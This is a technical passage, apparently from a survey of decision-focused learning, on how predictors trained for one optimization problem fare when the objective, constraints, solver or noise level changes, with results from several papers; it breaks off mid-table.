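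A truck going from the bottom left to the top right can take the left and top roads, which take 9 minutes, or the bottom and right roads, which take 13. The model predicts 19 minutes for the first route and 3 for the second, so the truck takes the slower route, for a regret of 4 minutes, even though the model's predictions could not have been better for the original trip.

The same thing happens on the full grid with the earlier junction adjustments, which add three minutes to every road into a junction and subtract three from every road out of it. These adjustments cancel on the original trip. Once the vertical roads reverse, a route that turns at the junction uses two roads that both used to lead in or both used to lead out, so its predicted total is off by six minutes. Combining large enough adjustments of this kind can make any chosen route of the new trip look the fastest without changing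 any decision on the original trip.

More training days wouldn't help, because a linear model can make these adjustments depend on the features and still choose the same route every day. Training on both trips would help, since it would penalize the adjustments that matter for the new trip.

SPO+ learns from the difference between two routes for the original trip, as do PFYL, DBB and LAVA. These differences contain no information about the junction adjustments, so plain gradient descent would leave that part of the predictions at its random starting values. Because the experiment used Adam, which rescales each parameter's steps, this part does change, but the training signal does not move it toward the true costs.

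PEAR's filter removes the same part of the error, but PEAR then puts some of it back. Putting it back may be a better explanation than the filter for PEAR's smaller loss on the new trip. Lee and colleagues varied the amount put back only on the original problems, and on the original trip, putting none back made almost no difference (4.2 percent regret either way). Repeating that comparison on the new trip would test this explanation directly.

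The prediction errors are consistent with this. Training on squared error gave the smallest error, followed by PEAR, PFYL, DBB, SPO+ and LAVA. The order by regret on the new trip is the same, except that PFYL and DBB, whose prediction errors were nearly equal, swap places.

### Why the knapsack result was different

With a capacity of 30 percent, every decision-focused method except LAVA still beat squared error. A knapsack solver that can split items takes them in order of value per kilogram until the knapsack is full. Doubling every predicted value or adding the same amount per kilogram to every item doesn't change this order. Both errors are harmless at any capacity, so changing the capacity doesn't expose them the way the new trip exposed the junction adjustments.

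Prediction accuracy also mattered less. PEAR had one of the largest prediction errors on the knapsack problem but the lowest regret at all four capacities tested, from 30 to 90 percent.

Changing the capacity changes which items are near the line between being included and left out. At 90 percent capacity, the solver leaves out only a few items, and training at 50 percent does little to teach the model to rank the least valuable items correctly. The model trained with squared error had a regret of 2.7 percent at 90 percent capacity, lower than every decision-focused method except PEAR (1.2 percent).

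Some of the increase at 30 percent comes from how regret is measured. A smaller knapsack holds less value, so the same loss is a larger percentage of the best total. This effect can multiply the percentages by at most about 1.67, and every method's regret rose by more than that. Several competing methods, including SPO+, reached the ten-minute limit on knapsack training, so they might have done better with more time.

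In the portfolio problem, the ban on short-selling hides forecast errors during training. A stock with a low predicted return gets a weight of zero, no matter how low the prediction is. If short-selling is then allowed, the size of the bet against the stock depends on the exact prediction, which decision-focused training did little to make accurate.

### Parameters that the model doesn't predict

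The objective can also change, but Capitaine and colleagues point out that existing studies of decision-focused learning assume it stays fixed. In the earlier x² example, models that had all made perfect decisions in training no longer performed equally well when the price of the safe option changed. The company knew the new price before it chose, but often a company learns of a change only after the decision.

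Xu, Wang and Teng (2024), in *E2E-AT*, prepare the predictor for such changes in an electricity network. A neural network forecasts only the demand, and the operator sets the generators accordingly. Once the actual demand is known, the operator corrects the plan by storing surplus power or, at much higher cost, cutting off some customers. Other quantities, such as generator costs and the electrical properties of the transmission lines, are fixed numbers in the optimization problem and may be wrong on the day.

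Write φ for these other quantities, φ̄ for their usual values, x for the forecaster's inputs and L for the final cost. For each training example, the loss is

α · L(θ; x, φ̄) + (1 − α) · max over (x′, φ′) near (x, φ̄) of L(θ; x′, φ′).

Here θ stands for the forecaster's parameters. With α = 1 this is ordinary decision-focused training, and with α = 0 only the worst case counts. (The paper's results appear to use the opposite convention, because they list ordinary training under α = 0.)

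The search for the worst case takes seven steps, each of which changes x and φ in the direction that raises the cost, then moves any value outside the allowed range back to the edge of that range. Each step requires solving the operator's problems again. To save time, Xu and colleagues use each round of calculations to update both the worst case and the forecaster, which keeps the number of solves about the same as in ordinary training.

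They tested the method with weather and demand data from a synthetic Texas power system, on a standard 14-node test network. The table gives the average cost when the worst-case search can change each line's susceptance (how readily it carries power) by up to 15 percent, or the weather inputs by up to 3 percent of their range.

| Training | No change | Changed lines | Changed inputs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
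| Ordinary decision-focused | 202 | 3,468 | 1,792 | 5,214 |
| Squared error, worst-case inputs | 437 | 3,882 | 1,126 | 4,624 |
| Decision-focused, worst-case inputs | 239 | 3,221 | 1,022 | 4,507 |
| Decision-focused, worst-case lines | 214 | 453 | 1,435 | 1,502 |
| Decision-focused, worst case of both | 275 | 496 | 1,226 | 1,274 |
| The same, with half the weight on the usual case | 239 | 508 | 978 | 1,054 |

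When the lines changed, the ordinary model's cost rose 17-fold. Training for the worst-case lines reduced this to about twofold and raised the cost on days without a change by only 6 percent. The forecaster's inputs don't include the altered lines, so the protection must come from different forecasts on all days, which presumably lead the operator to leave more room for corrections.

When Xu and colleagues changed the lines at random by up to 15 percent, the ordinary model's cost rose from 202 to 656, while the cost of the model trained for worst-case lines rose from 214 to 223. These figures still clearly favor robust training, and they are a better guide to its benefit in everyday operation than worst-case results, because lines don't normally change in the most harmful way possible.

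Preparing for inaccurate inputs helped little when the lines changed, particularly with squared error. In the last two rows, putting half the weight on the usual case lowered the cost both on normal days and under the combined change, so choosing a weight doesn't always mean doing worse in one to do better in the other.

The experiment never varied the generator costs, so it doesn't test a changed objective. It also didn't include a forecaster trained on ordinary squared error for comparison, so it can't show whether decision-focused training made the forecaster more sensitive to changed lines.

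### Certifying the worst case

A step-by-step search may miss the true worst case, so the costs in the table could be too low. Xu and colleagues show how to find the exact maximum cost in some cases by writing the whole pipeline as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

Each unit of the neural network outputs either its input or zero, whichever is larger, and a variable restricted to 0 or 1 records which applies. Optimality conditions can replace each of the operator's quadratic programs. They require every inequality constraint either to hold with equality or to have a multiplier (its shadow price) of zero, and another 0–1 variable records which. The remaining relations are linear, so a solver can search for the inputs with the highest cost and prove that no allowed inputs are worse.

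The exact search works only if the uncertain quantity enters the problem linearly and doesn't multiply a decision variable. A line's susceptance does multiply a decision variable, so the search can't certify the model against changed lines. Xu and colleagues certified the model only against changed inputs, and on only 15 examples because of the computing time. The exact search found higher costs than a 30-step gradient search did, which suggests that the seven-step gradient search may also have underestimated the costs for changed lines.

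### When the model predicts the constraints

A prediction error in a constraint can make a decision impossible to carry out. Suppose a company must load a van before it knows the free capacity, which turns out to be 100 kilograms. It has parcels of 60, 50 and 30 kilograms and earns a fee proportional to weight. The best load is 90 kilograms. If the model predicts a capacity of 115, the company loads 110 kilograms and overloads the van. If it predicts 85, the company loads only 80 and gives up some income.

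Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints*, use a separate loss for each mistake. Let gᵢ(w, ρ) be the amount by which decision w violates constraint i when the constraint parameters are ρ, with a negative value if there is room to spare. Let ŵ be the decision that follows from the predicted parameters ρ̂, let w* be the true best decision, and let m be a small margin. In simplified form, the losses are

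infeasibility loss = sum of max(0, m − gᵢ(ŵ, ρ̂)) over the constraints that ŵ actually violates,

optimality loss = sum of max(0, m + gᵢ(w*, ρ̂)) over all constraints.

The infeasibility loss pushes the prediction to rule out a decision that proved impossible, and the optimality loss pushes it to allow the decision that would have been best. In training, a smooth function replaces the maximum.

With a margin of 1 kilogram, a predicted capacity of 115 has an infeasibility loss of 1 − (110 − 115) = 6, which pushes the prediction down. A prediction of 85 has an optimality loss of 1 + (90 − 85) = 6, which pushes it up. Both losses are zero for any prediction from 91 to just under 110, because the company loads 90 kilograms throughout that range.

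Mandi and colleagues prove that the decision is optimal if both losses are zero. They also claim the converse, but the margin can make it fail. For example, a predicted capacity of 90.5 leads to the best load, yet the optimality loss is 0.5.

The training loss is α times the infeasibility loss plus (1 − α) times the optimality loss, so a larger α makes decisions more cautious. The experiments covered a knapsack problem with three capacity limits, where the model predicted either the item weights or the capacities. They also covered a brass factory that buys ore of uncertain metal content. Each table cell gives the percentage of decisions that were infeasible, then the average regret of the feasible decisions as a percentage of the best value.

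| Training | Knapsack weights | Knapsack capacities | Brass production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 33.5 / 6.3 | 58.8 / 17.1 | 53.2 / 16.9 |
| α = 0.2 | 95.2 / 1.7 | 79.1 / 12.3 | 79.0 / 8.1 |
| α = 0.5 | 13.4 / 8.1 | 5.3 / 39.2 | 47.1 / 27.0 |
| α = 0.8 | 6.5 / 12.7 | 3.8 / 42.8 | 17.4 / 48.6 |

The regret figures can mislead because they leave out infeasible decisions. With α = 0.2, the regret of 1.7 percent on the first problem is calculated from only the feasible decisions, which are fewer than 5 percent of the total. The model would be nearly worthless to a company that can't use infeasible decisions.

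Larger values of α gave far fewer infeasible decisions than squared error, but higher regret. None of the seven values tested, from 0.2 to 0.8, beat squared error on both measures in any of the three problems. The method lets users choose which of the two risks to reduce, and a factory that must meet its metal requirements may be willing to pay more for ore. *Score Function Gradient Estimation to Widen the Applicability of Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) reports the same trade-off for another training method, in which a higher penalty for infeasible decisions reduced their number but raised the regret of the feasible ones.

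A simpler way to get this choice is to train for accuracy and then add a safety margin, for example by planning with 90 percent of the predicted capacity. Mandi and colleagues didn't include this in their comparison, so it's unclear how much of the benefit requires decision-focused training. They also didn't change the true constraints after training. A cautious model should cope better if capacities later shrink, because it leaves more capacity unused, but it will waste even more if they grow.

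## Can one predictor serve several optimization problems?

A delivery company usually uses the same predicted travel times to solve many problems, such as planning dozens of trips with different starts, destinations and stops. A predictor trained for one trip can fail on another, as the last section showed. The company can train the predictor on all its problems if it knows them in advance. Otherwise, it needs a predictor with a more general property, such as accuracy or calibration.

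### Training on several problems at once

Tang and Khalil (2022), in *Multi-Task Predict-then-Optimize*, add up the decision losses of several problems, or tasks. When all the tasks use the same roads, the model predicts one set of travel times, and the solver computes a separate route for each task. Training then lowers

total loss = sum over tasks t of uₜ · (decision loss on task t).

The weights uₜ keep one task from dominating the others. GradNorm adjusts these weights during training so that the tasks' gradients are similar in size. When the tasks need different costs, they share the early layers of a neural network, and each has its own final layers.

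Combining different kinds of problem can expose errors that would go unnoticed with only one kind. Suppose a model adds five minutes to the predicted travel time of every road that touches a certain town. Every round trip that visits each town once uses exactly two of those roads, so all such trips look ten minutes longer and the best one stays the same. On a trip between two other towns, only the routes through that town look longer, so the error can change which route looks fastest.

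But good decisions on two problems don't guarantee good decisions on a third. In the last section's block example, the roads take 4 minutes (top), 7 (bottom), 5 (left) and 6 (right). Suppose trucks can use them in both directions, and a model predicts 10, 13, 0.5 and 1.5. On both diagonal trips it predicts the exact difference between the two routes, so its regret is zero. From the bottom left corner to the bottom right, the direct road takes 7 minutes and the other three sides take 15. The model predicts 13 and 12, so the truck takes the three sides and arrives 8 minutes later than it would have by the direct road.

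Tang and Khalil tested joint training on several round-trip and shortest-path problems in a simulated network of 30 towns. With 100 training examples, a joint model that used GradNorm and an added squared-error term had lower regret than separate models for each task. The two-stage model predicted costs more accurately but had much higher regret. With 1,000 examples, joint training lost its advantage, which suggests that it helped mainly by making better use of scarce data.

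A second experiment predicted paths for three species from pictures of a video-game map. Separate models again improved as the data grew and could overtake the joint one. Both experiments tested the models on new data but on the same tasks as in training, so the results don't show how a joint model would do on a new trip.

### Training for a range of objectives

In *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023) study objectives that change after training. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes a series of actions and tries to collect as much reward as possible. The predictor is a transition model, which might predict a patient's next state from the current state and the treatment. A planner uses these predictions to compute a policy, a rule for choosing treatments.

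The reward is a weighted sum of several aims, such as shrinking a tumor and limiting side effects. Changing the weights doesn't change the biology, so a perfect transition model would work for any weights. But decision-focused training puts a simple model's errors where the current reward doesn't penalize them.

In one of their examples, an agent can step in either of two directions. A step covers 1.5 units in the first direction and 5 in the second, but the model can use only one step length for both. The training reward depends only on the first direction, so decision-focused training produces a step length near 1.5.

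A new reward then also increases with progress in the second direction, up to a cliff at 13. From position 10, the model predicts that another step leads to 11.5, but it leads to 15, beyond the cliff. The model trained for accuracy uses the average step length, 3.25, and predicts 13.25, so the planner avoids the step.

Sharma and colleagues propose robust decision-focused training, which solves

maximize the average of J(θ, w) over w, subject to J(θ, w̄) ≥ δ.

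J(θ, w) is the total reward that a policy earns in the true environment when the planner uses transition model θ and reward weights w. The training weights are w̄, and δ is the lowest acceptable reward under them. The user supplies a range for w, and the method trains on evenly spaced values within it. This amounts to multi-task training in which each set of weights is a task.

They also prove upper limits on the loss from an imperfect model. For an ordinary decision-focused model used with a new reward, the limit is γ·r/(1 − γ)², where r is the largest reward per step and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and r = 1, the limit is 90, although no policy can earn more than 10 in total. The limit is therefore too loose to show that the ordinary model does badly.

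Their simulation of a problem with 20 states is more convincing. They trained both models for a weight of 0.2. For weights above 0.8, the robust model's guaranteed maximum loss was smaller than the ordinary model's actual loss.

In a cancer simulator, the robust model also did better when patients could tolerate only four to six doses. It reduced the average tumor diameter by about 35 percent, compared with 20 percent for the ordinary decision-focused model. For patients who could tolerate more doses, both models reduced it by about 50 percent. Several decision-focused models had similar rewards under the training weights but very different rewards under other weights, so the training reward alone didn't determine which model would transfer well.

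The robust model was still inaccurate, with a typical error for drug concentration of 1.70, compared with 3.94 for the ordinary decision-focused model and 0.14 for the accuracy-trained one. It overestimated the concentration late in treatment, which led the planner to withhold the drug when side effects mattered more. This error was useful within the chosen range of rewards but could be harmful outside that range.

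On records of 5,939 intensive-care stays, the ordinary decision-focused model did much worse when the weights moved from blood pressure and kidney function toward consciousness and oxygen levels. The accuracy-trained model was less sensitive to the change but had low rewards overall. The robust model did best. These rewards are estimates from past treatment records, because nobody treated patients with the new policies.

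### Staying close to an accurate model

A company that can't list its future problems can still use accuracy to choose among models that make equally good decisions today. In the earlier x² example, every rising line through (1, 1) had zero regret in training. Adding a very small multiple of squared error to the regret loss favors the most accurate of these lines, 3.25x − 2.25.

If the safe option's price rises from 1 to 4, this line's mean regret is 0.004, compared with 0.018 for least squares and 0.78 for the line ĉ = x. Minimizing regret alone does not determine a single predictor, and a small accuracy term can prevent much of the resulting harm while keeping the advantage of decision-focused training.

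Tang and Khalil found that adding squared error to SPO+ consistently lowered regret, although they didn't change the problems after training. Sharma and colleagues argue that an earlier approach that combines accuracy with decision quality fails when the new reward is very different from the training reward, but they didn't test this because their experiments don't include that approach.

A mixture penalizes large prediction errors but doesn't put a firm limit on any one of them. *DFF* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds such a limit through decision-focused fine-tuning, which starts from an accurate model and multiplies each of its predictions by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A small neural network trained on SPO+ computes these factors from the features. The original model stays fixed, so it can be a decision tree or a simulator that doesn't provide gradients.

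In the two-route example, Model A predicted 34 and 33 minutes, but the true times were 30 and 35. With ε = 0.05, the predictions can change to 32.3 and 34.65, which is enough to select the faster route.

Yang and colleagues prove that the root-mean-square error rises by at most ε times the root-mean-square size of the original predictions. They also show that the cosine of the angle between the original and new prediction vectors is at least √(1 − ε²).

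The limit on each prediction also has a consequence for decisions on new problems, which follows from a short calculation. Let ĉ and c̃ be the original and tuned predictions, and let ŵ and w̃ be the decisions they lead to. If the predicted costs are positive and decisions have no negative entries, then

(1 − ε) ĉ·w̃ ≤ c̃·w̃ ≤ c̃·ŵ ≤ (1 + ε) ĉ·ŵ.

Under the original model's predictions, the tuned decision therefore costs at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times as much as the original one. This factor is 1.5 for ε = 0.2 and 3 for ε = 0.5. The bound holds for any feasible region, including one not used in training. But it limits only the additional harm from tuning, so both decisions may be bad if the original predictions are wrong.

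The table gives regret as a percentage of the best possible total, followed by the mean squared error. The SPO+ column shows results for a separate neural network trained without a limit on its predictions.

| Problem | Original model | After fine-tuning | SPO+ network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network flow, dataset 1 | 4.49 / 0.303 | 4.39 / 0.311 | 4.63 / 1.92 |
| Network flow, dataset 2 | 4.88 / 0.323 | 4.81 / 0.326 | 9.43 / 1.80 |
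| Portfolio, dataset 1 | 16.08 / 0.318 | 15.97 / 0.336 | 14.74 / 0.498 |
| Portfolio, dataset 2 | 15.92 / 0.339 | 15.91 / 0.341 | 23.55 / 0.708 |
| Ride-hailing subsidies, tree model | 2.54 / 0.45 | 2.39 / 0.49 | 2.40 / 2.04 |
| Ride-hailing subsidies, simulator | 2.79 / 0.0259 | 2.11 / 0.0261 | – |

Fine-tuning helped most with the simulator, which the ride-hailing company DiDi built to estimate how customers in different cities respond to subsidies. It reduced regret there by about a quarter, but the gains on the four synthetic datasets were small. Even with ε = 0.5, which allows changes of up to 50 percent, the squared error rose only slightly.

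Results on the subsidy problem show why the limit may be useful. The fine-tuned tree model and the SPO+ network had almost the same regret, but the tree model's predictions had less than a quarter of the squared error, so an analyst could use them for another purpose with less risk. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, and they leave training for several tasks to future work.

### When a neural network replaces the solver

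Predictions can also fail when a different solver uses them, even if the optimization problem stays the same. In *Learning Joint Models of Prediction and Optimization*, Kotary, Di Vito and colleagues train a neural network to imitate a solver. The network takes a cost vector and returns an approximate solution much faster than ordinary optimization software. Because it is differentiable, it could also make decision-focused training easier.

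A neural network that imitates a solver is reliable only for costs like the true costs it was trained on. Decision-focused training changes the predictor, and its outputs may move far from any realistic costs. An exact solver can still find the best decision for these predicted costs, but the neural network may return a poor one. The network's gradients also become unreliable, so further training can push the predictions in the wrong direction.

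Kotary and colleagues tested this on a portfolio problem, a nonconvex problem with many local minima, and power generation planning. The table shows the percentage regret of each method's best variant in one of their settings, where they generated the features by passing the true parameters through a random four-layer network.

| Method | Portfolio | Nonconvex problem | Power generation |
|---|---|---|---|
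| Two-stage, ordinary solver | 4.5 | 37 | 1.5 |
| Decision-focused, differentiable solver | 1.4 | 118 | – |
| Decision-focused, learned solver | 119 | 804 | 414 |
| The same, starting from an accurate predictor | 23 | 198 | 55 |
| Decision predicted directly from features | 2.1 | 9.8 | 0.4 |

Starting from an accurate predictor cut the learned-solver method's regret by a factor of about four to eight, but its predictions could still drift during training. The method did worse than two-stage training in eight of nine cases, which covered three problems at three levels of feature complexity. A firm limit like the one in fine-tuning might keep the predictions within the range where the learned solver works, but neither paper tests this combination.

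Kotary and colleagues propose training one network to predict the decision directly from the features. This removes the mismatch and gave the lowest regret on two of the three problems in the table. However, the network doesn't predict costs, so a company can't reuse its output when a road closes or the trip changes.

### Calibration for many users

A provider of predictions may not know its users' optimization problems. For example, clinics using the same skin-disease predictions may have different treatments and costs. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposes a guarantee that covers many such users without a separate model for each.

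Ordinary calibration means that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20 percent probability of disease, about 20 should have it. With many possible diseases, checking every combination of predicted probabilities takes too much data. Decision calibration checks only the averages that matter for the users' decisions.

Let p̂ be the predicted probabilities, Y the true disease, and Ŷ a disease drawn at random from p̂. A decision rule δ picks an action from p̂, and the loss ℓ depends on the disease and the action. A model is decision-calibrated for a family of losses if

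average of ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂)) = average of ℓ(Y, δ(p̂))

for every loss in the family and every rule δ that would be optimal for some loss in the family if the predictions were correct. A clinic can then calculate its average loss before it learns the true diagnoses. It also can't lower that loss by switching to a rule designed for another loss in the family.

Zhao and colleagues study all losses with K actions. For these losses, a model is calibrated if the average prediction matches the average outcome in every region that a K-way linear classifier can mark off in the space of predictions. Their algorithm searches for the classifier whose regions have the largest errors, shifts the predictions in each region by the average error there, and repeats. They prove that the required number of samples is polynomial in K and the number of diseases, and that squared error rises by at most a small tolerance.

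The recalibration algorithm was tested on a skin-disease classifier with seven categories and about 90 percent accuracy. Over 500 random loss functions with three actions, it greatly narrowed the gap between predicted and actual loss but reduced the actual loss only slightly. It helped less on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, with 1,000 categories.

The guarantee still holds under some changes to the constraints. If a clinic can no longer offer one of its K treatments, its new problem is equivalent to one with K treatments in which two are identical, so it remains in the family. But the loss function can't depend directly on the patient's features, so the guarantee doesn't cover treatments available only to certain patients.

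Routing problems also have too many possible actions for this guarantee to be practical. Even a 30-town round trip has about 4 × 10³⁰ possible orders, and each one counts as an action. The theorem also assumes a finite set of outcomes, but travel times can vary continuously.

Calibration alone doesn't make predictions useful. If it rains on half of all days, a forecast of 50 percent every day is calibrated for every user but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Calibration can also fail after a covariate shift. Suppose a model predicts a 20 percent risk for two equally large groups of patients whose true risks are 10 and 30 percent. If the second group grows to three quarters of the patients, the actual average risk rises to 25 percent, while the model still predicts 20.

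### What an omnipredictor guarantees

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, ask for more than calibration. Their guarantee compares the model with a class of decision rules that use the features directly. For every loss ℓ in a chosen family, there must be a function k that turns the model's prediction p(x) into an action such that

average of ℓ(Y, k(p(x))) ≤ lowest average of ℓ(Y, f(x)) over rules f in the class + ε.

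Training the model doesn't require knowing ℓ, and the user can choose k without the training data. The constant rain forecast fails this test if, for example, a simple rule based on cloud cover predicts rain well.

The original method uses multicalibration, which groups inputs with similar predictions and requires every function in the chosen class to have at most a small covariance with the outcome within each group. For example, if mornings with thick clouds and mornings with thin clouds both received a 50 percent forecast but had different frequencies of rain, the forecast would need to change.

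Gopalan and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated model is an omnipredictor for a broad family of convex losses that don't change too steeply. Their proof also requires the total loss to be an average over separate inputs, with one real-valued action per input. They show that multicalibration alone doesn't guarantee this for nonconvex losses.

According to *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023), later work extended the result to nonconvex losses by requiring calibration and multiaccuracy instead. Multiaccuracy means that prediction errors average to zero when multiplied by each function in a chosen set. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) uses the same combination for yes-or-no outcomes.

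For these outcomes, the argument is short. Let Δ(a) be the loss of action a when the outcome is yes minus its loss when the outcome is no. The actual average loss differs from the loss calculated from the prediction p by

average of (Y − p) · Δ(a).

Calibration makes this difference zero when the action depends only on p. Multiaccuracy makes it zero when the action is f(x), if its set of functions includes Δ(f(x)). Both calculated losses are then correct on average. The omnipredictor's action has the lowest calculated loss, so its actual loss is no higher than f's. Small errors remain when calibration and multiaccuracy are approximate.

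Numerical outcomes can require more than one predicted number. Suppose an outcome is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise uniform between 0.8 and 1. The best prediction for squared error is the mean, 0.54, but for absolute error it is the median, about 0.83. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) therefore considers models that predict several statistics, chosen so that they approximately determine the expected loss of each action. When costs are linear, predicting the mean cost vector is enough.

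These guarantees also depend on the comparison class, so an omnipredictor can match the best rule in a weak class and still make poor decisions. The original theorem treats inputs separately, so it doesn't cover a budget that limits how many patients can be treated in total.

However, multicalibration can protect against some covariate shifts. Gopalan and colleagues extend the guarantee to separate groups within the population. If the guarantee holds separately for rainy, dry and snowy days, it still holds when snow becomes more common. It doesn't cover a change in costs within a group.

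### Which inputs does a constrained problem need?

A predictor can't serve a new problem well if it no longer receives the inputs that problem requires. In *DEPICT*, Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) study which inputs can be dropped without changing a constrained decision. Their method, DePICT, measures how much the optimal decision moves when each input changes slightly, averages this over a sample of typical conditions, and keeps the inputs with the largest effects.

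An input may appear in the optimization problem without affecting the decision. For example, if a company converts both its budget and its prices from dollars to euros, the exchange rate appears in the constraint, but the company can still afford the same things.

For smooth problems whose binding constraints stay the same, Grover and colleagues give an exact test. Let A contain the gradients of the binding constraints with respect to the decision. Let Cⱼ measure how input j shifts those constraints, and let Gⱼ measure how it changes the balance between the objective and the constraints at the optimum. The input has no first-order effect on the decision exactly when

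Cⱼ = 0 and Gⱼ = Aᵀv for some vector v.

The second condition means that changes in the constraints' shadow prices can offset the effect, leaving the decision unchanged. When an input affects only the costs, Lee and colleagues' projection removes these same changes from the training signal.

If an input affects the best decision, dropping it causes an error that later training can't fully remove, because the model can't adjust its decision when only that input changes. The error may still be small if another input usually changes with the missing one. In a controlled test, DePICT identified exactly the relevant inputs, and a linear predictor that used them had a regret of 0.009, compared with 0.475 for the strongest competing method.

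The test is less useful for ordinary linear programs. A small cost change usually leaves the solver at the same corner, so all inputs that affect only the costs appear irrelevant. In a routing problem, a company that applied the test directly could discard traffic data even though a large enough delay would change the route. It would first have to smooth the problem or look for changes large enough to move the decision to another corner.

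An input that is irrelevant to one problem may also be essential to another. Suppose a company splits its traffic between two routes in a smoothed problem, and rain slows both by the same amount. Rain doesn't affect the split, so DePICT would drop rain as an input. If the company can later use a new covered toll road that takes 50 minutes in any weather, it needs to know how much rain slows the other two routes. A predictor without weather data can't estimate this, however it is trained. To serve several problems, a predictor needs every input that matters to at least one of them.

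## Does noise in the training labels hurt decision-focused training more?

Even a predictor with every relevant input is trained on costs that are partly random. Two mornings with the same traffic, weather and hour can have different travel times, and the recorded times may also contain errors. The best decision depends on the average cost for the given features, but each record contains only one outcome.

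Suppose two routes take 30 and 32 minutes on average under certain conditions, and the two times vary independently from day to day, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The route that is slower on average is then faster on 39 percent of days. A model trained on each day's best decision gets the wrong label on those days.

### Empirical and expected regret

Schutte and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regret. Empirical regret is the decision regret defined earlier, calculated from the recorded costs of a single day. Expected regret uses the mean cost vector c̄ for the given features:

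c̄·w(ĉ) − c̄·w(c̄).

In the example, the expected regret is 0 for the first route and 2 minutes for the second. Their average empirical regrets are 1.9 and 3.9 minutes, because even the better route is slower on some days. The extra 1.9 minutes is the same for both routes, so with unlimited data, minimizing empirical regret leads to the same decisions as minimizing expected regret.

With limited data, the training method matters. Suppose the company has records of 25 days with these features. Training with squared error averages the times on each route, so most of the noise cancels out, and the model has an 8 percent chance of picking the slower route. Minimizing total empirical regret would do equally well, since it also selects the route with the lower total time.

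But regret has no useful gradient, so training uses surrogates, which can handle noise differently. If the predicted times are equal, each day shifts the SPO+ predictions by the same amount toward favoring that day's faster route, whether it was faster by one minute or by twenty. SPO+ therefore ends up favoring the route that was faster on more days, like a majority vote. PFYL does too, because it adjusts the predictions until, with random noise added to them, each route is the faster one as often as it was in the records. The majority vote has a 13 percent probability of picking the slower route.

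If the noise is skewed, more data may not help. Suppose a bridge takes 28 minutes on four days out of five and 60 minutes on the fifth, while another road always takes 30. The bridge is slower on average, at 34.4 minutes, but it is faster on most days, so both surrogates choose it no matter how many days the company records.

PFYL can also go wrong with symmetric noise when there are more than two options. Suppose two routes take almost exactly 30 minutes every day, and a third averages 31 with a standard deviation of 10. The third route is the fastest on 46 percent of days and each of the others on only 27 percent, so PFYL ranks the third route first. Schutte and colleagues prove a related result for three or more options with equal mean costs. If some options hardly vary, each of the highly variable ones is more likely to have the lowest recorded cost. They conclude that training on empirical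 regret is biased toward costs with high variance, even with plenty of data. However, this bias comes from the surrogate, since minimizing empirical regret itself would select one of the 30-minute routes given enough data.

Noise also makes direct training on regret less efficient when the features vary. In the earlier example from Hu and colleagues, the best decision changes at a feature value of 0. With 1,000 records spread evenly between −1 and 1, switching at 0 and switching at 0.1 lead to different decisions on only about 50 of them. Direct training can average the noise over only those 50 records when it compares the two switching points, while least squares uses all 1,000. Without noise, direct training would have a regret of roughly 1/n² in this example, so noise slows it to the n^(−2/3) rate reported earlier.

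### Too few records

Schutte and colleagues distinguish this irreducible noise, called aleatoric uncertainty, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data. They illustrate epistemic uncertainty with a coffee stand whose owner turns each day's chocolate into hot chocolate, cookies or ice cream. In the recorded data, hot chocolate earned the most on the coldest days, ice cream earned the most on the warmest days, and cookies were never the best choice.

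A model trained on empirical regret can then predict almost any profit for cookies, as long as that prediction is never the highest on a recorded day. It is likely to predict too little and never choose cookies, even at temperatures in between, where they would probably earn the most. Least squares uses the recorded profits from cookies, but it also makes mistakes in this example because a straight line fits those profits poorly.

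### Three losses for noisy or scarce data

Schutte and colleagues propose three replacements for empirical regret. The robust optimization (RO) loss is

c·(w(ĉ) − w_RO(c)),

where w_RO(c) is the decision with the lowest worst-case cost if the recorded costs may be somewhat wrong. Suppose one route is a single 30-minute road, and another consists of three 11-minute roads. If any one road may take 50 percent longer than recorded, the worst cases are 45 and 38.5 minutes, so the robust choice is the second route. The loss doesn't maximize regret over the possible errors, as the measurement-error loss of Yamao and colleagues does. It only changes the decision that serves as the target.

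The top-k loss compares the model's decision with the k best decisions for the recorded costs, w₁(c) to w_k(c), instead of only the best:

(1/k) · sum over j of c·(w(ĉ) − wⱼ(c)).

At the coffee stand, cookies would count as a good decision on days when they were the second most profitable choice, so training would reward more accurate predictions of their profit. Noise also changes a list of the ten best routes less than it changes which route ranks first.

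The k-nearest-neighbor (k-NN) loss changes the costs as well. It finds the k training records with the most similar features, blends each one's costs cⱼ with the recorded costs c, and averages the regret:

c′ⱼ = v·cⱼ + (1 − v)·c,

(1/k) · sum over j of c′ⱼ·(w(ĉ) − w(c′ⱼ)).

The experiments use k = 10 and v = 0.5. If the neighbors have the same mean costs, averaging the blended records removes about 70 percent of the noise variance. In the two-route example, the slower route would then look faster about 30 percent of the time instead of 39. Neighbors with different features may have different mean costs, though, so a larger v or k reduces noise but adds some bias.

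The RO and top-k losses change only the second term of regret, which doesn't depend on the prediction, so they don't change its true gradient. They work because SPO+ and PFYL use the best recorded decision as a target in their gradients. All three losses add computation mainly before training. With ten neighbors and 100 passes through the data, the solver runs at most 110 times per record instead of 101.

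### Where the losses helped

Schutte and colleagues trained linear models with SPO+ and PFYL on three problems. The two simulated problems were finding shortest paths on a ten-by-ten grid and planning round trips through 20 towns. The true costs were degree-six polynomials of five features, so the linear models were misspecified. At full noise, they multiplied each cost by a random factor between 0 and 2. The table gives regret on new data as a percentage of the best possible cost, averaged over 20 generated datasets.

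| Problem and number of records | Noise | Squared error | SPO+ | SPO+ with k-NN | PFYL | PFYL with k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, 100 | None | 16.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
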